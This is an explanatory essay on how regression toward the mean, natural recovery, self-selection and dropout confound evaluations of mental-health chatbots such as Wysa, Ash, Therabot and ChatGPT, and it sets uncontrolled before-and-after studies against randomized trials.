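Suppose 300 people each have an average score of 10 over the year. In any two weeks, a random third of them score 6, a third score 10 and a third score 14. The 100 people scoring 14, who are having a bad time, install a chatbot that does nothing. A month later, about a third of these 100 score 6, a third 10 and a third 14, so their average has fallen from 14 to 10. Over the same month, the average of the 200 people who didn't install the chatbot has risen from 8 to 10.

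Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. People selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average the next time. If the spread of scores stays the same, then

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

where r is the correlation between the two scores. In the example r is zero, but real depression scores persist from one month to the next. With an average of 10 and a correlation of 0.6, people who start at 19 would drop to 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 15.4. That is an improvement of 3.6 points without any help.

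People also recover on their own. Someone who downloads a chatbot after a break-up will probably feel better in two months with or without it.

### Heavy and light users of Wysa

In *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being*, Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian (2018) studied Wysa, a chatbot app that offers exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy and similar methods. They selected 129 users who had the highest possible score on the first two questions of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and who answered the whole questionnaire exactly twice, at least two weeks apart. They classed users as heavy if they also opened Wysa at least once between those two days, and as light if they did not.

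| Group | Users | First score | Second score | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 108 | 18.92 | 13.07 | 5.84 |
| Light users | 21 | 19.86 | 16.33 | 3.52 |

Everyone began with the top score on two questions, so their scores on those questions could only stay the same or improve. Inkster and colleagues expected regression toward the mean and attributed the light users' improvement to it. They therefore relied on the difference between the groups, which was 2.3 points.

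This was a sensible precaution, but users decided whether to open the app between the questionnaires. Depression drains people's energy, so users who start to recover in the first week may be more likely to return and finish an exercise, which would make their improvement a cause of their use. About 90% of the users also reported a recent major event or change in their lives, most often a relationship problem, and people recover from these at different speeds. Everyone in the comparison used Wysa, and the study has no second score for anyone who deleted the app early.

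The gap is also imprecise. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 5.3 points. The reported p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test for a difference in the heavy users' favor, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

*Understanding Digital Mental Health Needs and Usage*, an analysis of Wysa data from the COVID-19 pandemic, selected users in a similar way. Its depression sample included 2,061 people who scored at least 10 on a first questionnaire and completed a second one 14 to 31 days later. Having 16 times as many people makes the estimate of the average change much more precise but doesn't make it any clearer what caused the change.

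Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) later ran a randomized trial of Wysa, reported in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, with patients in London waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service. After 12 weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.62 points in the Wysa group and by 2.59 points in the control group. A study of the Wysa group alone would have shown the 2.62-point improvement, but not that patients in the control group improved by almost as much.

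Both the Wysa and control groups averaged nearly six therapy sessions during the trial, so it tested what Wysa adds to ordinary care. The trial was also far too small. Meinert and colleagues planned for 480 patients but randomized only 76, of whom 46 completed the follow-up. After adjustment for starting scores, the confidence interval runs from a benefit of 2.8 points to a harm of 3.4, so even a benefit as large as the 2018 gap remains possible. The patients were also less depressed at the start than the 2018 users, with an average score of 11.6.

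### Before and after with Ash

Newer chatbots generate their replies with language models, but companies still evaluate them with before-and-after scores. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used Ash, a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. After ten weeks, depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.79. The fall in depression equals about 4.6 points on the PHQ-9, based on the standard deviation of scores at the start.

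Participants had responded to advertisements and scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or a similar anxiety questionnaire, so we would expect regression toward the mean. They started at 15.45 on the PHQ-9. If we again assume an average of 10 and a correlation of 0.6, their scores would fall by 2.2 points without treatment, nearly half of the observed fall. Natural recovery and other treatment could account for more.

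Hull and colleagues acknowledge that spontaneous recovery or placebo effects may explain the improvement. They argue that the improvement is larger than other studies found in control groups, including a placebo effect of 0.28 SD and a spontaneous remission rate of 12.5%. But a remission rate is the share of people who recover, so it isn't comparable to an average change in scores. The people in those studies may also have joined at a different point in their illness, and we can't tell from other studies how these 299 people would have done without Ash.

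Selective dropout makes the comparison harder still. To be included, participants had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, which excludes anyone who tried Ash and left at once. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot that does nothing. Half of them improve by 6 points on their own and half don't change, so the average improvement is 3 points. If 45 of those who improved answer the follow-up, but only 15 of the others do, the reported improvement is

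45 × 6 / 60 = 4.5 points

Missing answers can also hide harm. Hull and colleagues report that depression got worse by week six in 5 of 217 participants, or 2.3%, but this leaves out 82 of the original 299. If 20 of those 82 had also got worse, the rate among all 299 would be 8.4%. The researchers' checks on missing scores found no significant differences, but such checks can't show how the missing participants actually fared.

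The share of participants who had at least one session fell from 99% in the first two weeks to 54% in weeks seven to ten and 35% in the second half of the year. The average improvement in depression was as large after a year as after ten weeks, even though the median participant sent no messages in the last six months. Ash may have taught people something that lasted, but the same pattern would appear if most of the improvement had little to do with Ash.

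Hull and colleagues also found that, within the "improving" groups, people who used Ash more tended to improve more. They had formed these groups using the same kind of symptom scores that they used to measure improvement, and they measured use and improvement over the same two weeks. The analysis therefore can't show whether using Ash more made people feel better or feeling better made them use it more. Three of the five researchers are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, a fourth holds shares as an adviser, and the fifth received a research grant from the company.

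Two later studies of Ash have similar weaknesses. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tracked 1,284 new users over four weeks, again without a control group. It measured life satisfaction, sleep quality and other outcomes with one question each. Answers to single questions fluctuate a lot, which increases regression toward the mean among people who start at a low point.

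*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active users of Ash with people who registered but never became active. The active users reported better outcomes in mental and physical health, acute care use, management of chronic conditions and functioning at work. The paper acknowledges that the groups were self-selected and that the results can't be interpreted causally, but it interprets the consistency across so many outcomes as a sign that Ash may help. Healthy-user bias would produce the same consistency, because people who are healthier or better organized to begin with would probably do better on all of these measures even without Ash. An apparent benefit on every measure is therefore more a reason to suspect bias than evidence that Ash helps.

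### A therapy chatbot against a waiting list

Like the Ash study, the trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, but it also had a control group. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group got daily prompts to use it. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that all three kinds of symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

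This is much stronger evidence of benefit than the Ash results. People in both groups joined with serious symptoms, so regression toward the mean and natural recovery should have lowered scores about equally in both and do not explain the difference between them. Yet Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) opens with the "significant improvements in participants' symptoms" and describes a trial of 106 people. That is about half of the 210 participants and probably counts only those who got Therabot, leaving out the comparison group that makes the trial informative.

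However, a waiting list is a weak comparison. The people on it knew they weren't getting the chatbot, while the others expected help and got a daily reminder. That expectation and attention may explain some of the difference, especially since people rated their own symptoms, such as low mood. The trial supports offering Therabot to people who would otherwise get nothing. It doesn't show that Therabot works better than a simpler app or as well as a therapist, or that it would help people who stop using it without reminders.

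A newer trial used a stricter comparison by giving its control group an activity. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly divided 300 first-semester students into three groups. For two weeks, the students exchanged daily messages with another student, chatted daily with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students with a human partner, but by only about 2% in each of the other two groups. The chatbot might have looked slightly helpful if the control group had done nothing, but it had no detectable benefit over one sentence of journaling. But the chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model, and lonely students starting university aren't the patients Therabot was built for.

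### Does heavy use of ChatGPT make people lonelier?

Studies disagree on whether choosing to chat more is associated with more or less loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who sent more messages to a chatbot over a week had slightly larger falls in loneliness (p = 0.046). In the most detailed research so far, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found the opposite over four weeks.

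*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined data from ordinary users with a randomized trial. For the user data, the researchers used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection, surveyed 4,076 users, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users rarely had emotional conversations, while a small minority had them often. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

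The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine conditions. OpenAI says the trial was designed to identify how features such as personality and voice affect users.

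The two parts give different answers depending on who made the choice:

| Comparison | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text on ChatGPT | Users | Most emotional cues 3 to 10 times as common with voice |
| Voice against text in the trial | Chance | No clear increase in emotional cues with voice |
| More against less time in the trial | Participants | More time associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less socializing |

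Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. An analyst with only the platform data could easily have concluded that voice makes people emotional. The trial's assigned tasks may have muted a real effect, but the contrast between the platform data and the trial still demonstrates self-selection well.

The association between time and loneliness lacks the protection of randomization because participants chose how long to continue past the same five-minute minimum. On average they spent about 5 minutes a day, while the heaviest user spent nearly 28. Random assignment made the nine groups similar at the start, but it did not make heavy and light users within each group similar.

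Heavier ChatGPT users in the trial tended to decline in socializing (r = −0.22), and a low starting point doesn't explain this. People who socialized less at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), but people with low starting scores tended to improve, as regression toward the mean would predict. Events during the month could still explain the decline. If a participant's closest friend moved away in the second week, she would see fewer people, feel lonelier and have more free evenings for ChatGPT.

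Random assignment doesn't fully protect even the trial's main results for voice from selection bias. Participants with either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text, but only in an analysis that adjusted for time spent. The voices themselves affected that time, and people averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Six minutes a day is therefore ordinary use with the engaging voice but unusually heavy use with text. If heavy users are doing worse for other reasons, comparing people at equal times makes the voice look better than it is. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would avoid this.

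Dropout is another concern, because more than 60% of the recruits didn't finish. Each condition kept at least 99 people, which is a reassuring number, but the people who left may have differed between conditions.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialized less. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the season or other events that month could have caused these changes. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included a group without a chatbot. Without one, their trial can compare versions of ChatGPT, but not use with non-use. To find out whether heavy use is harmful, researchers could randomly assign some willing heavy users to a limit of a few minutes a day.

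Following people for longer doesn't settle the question either. 404 Media also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 people, in which people who used chatbots more were lonelier later, and lonelier people later used chatbots more. Both links were small. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, thinks this suggests a feedback loop but warns that other changes in people's lives could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

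### Engagement, retention and satisfaction

Engagement is a poor measure of how much people benefit from a chatbot, although they can't benefit without using it. The students in British Columbia sent 8 to 10 messages a day whether they were writing to a person or a chatbot, but only those writing to a person became significantly less lonely.

Retention measures whether people come back. They may return because the chatbot helps, because they are still depressed or because they have become dependent on it. People who leave may be disappointed or may have recovered. To find out why people left, a company has to contact them, and it still needs a comparison group to determine whether the chatbot contributed to any recovery.

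Satisfaction ratings measure how people feel about the conversations. At Wysa, 68% of the responses to questions in the app were favorable. Most of the responses were to a question at the end of a session about whether the chatbot had helped the user feel better yet. Feeling better for an evening has some value, but it doesn't mean that the user's depression has lifted. The ratings also overrepresent heavy users, about 80% of whom gave feedback, compared with 43% of light users.

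None of these measures is evidence of benefit by itself, because none shows how the same people would have felt without the chatbot. They are more useful alongside a randomized trial. In the London trial, interviews with four patients suggested that Wysa's limitations had discouraged people from using it, which may be one reason it made no detectable difference.
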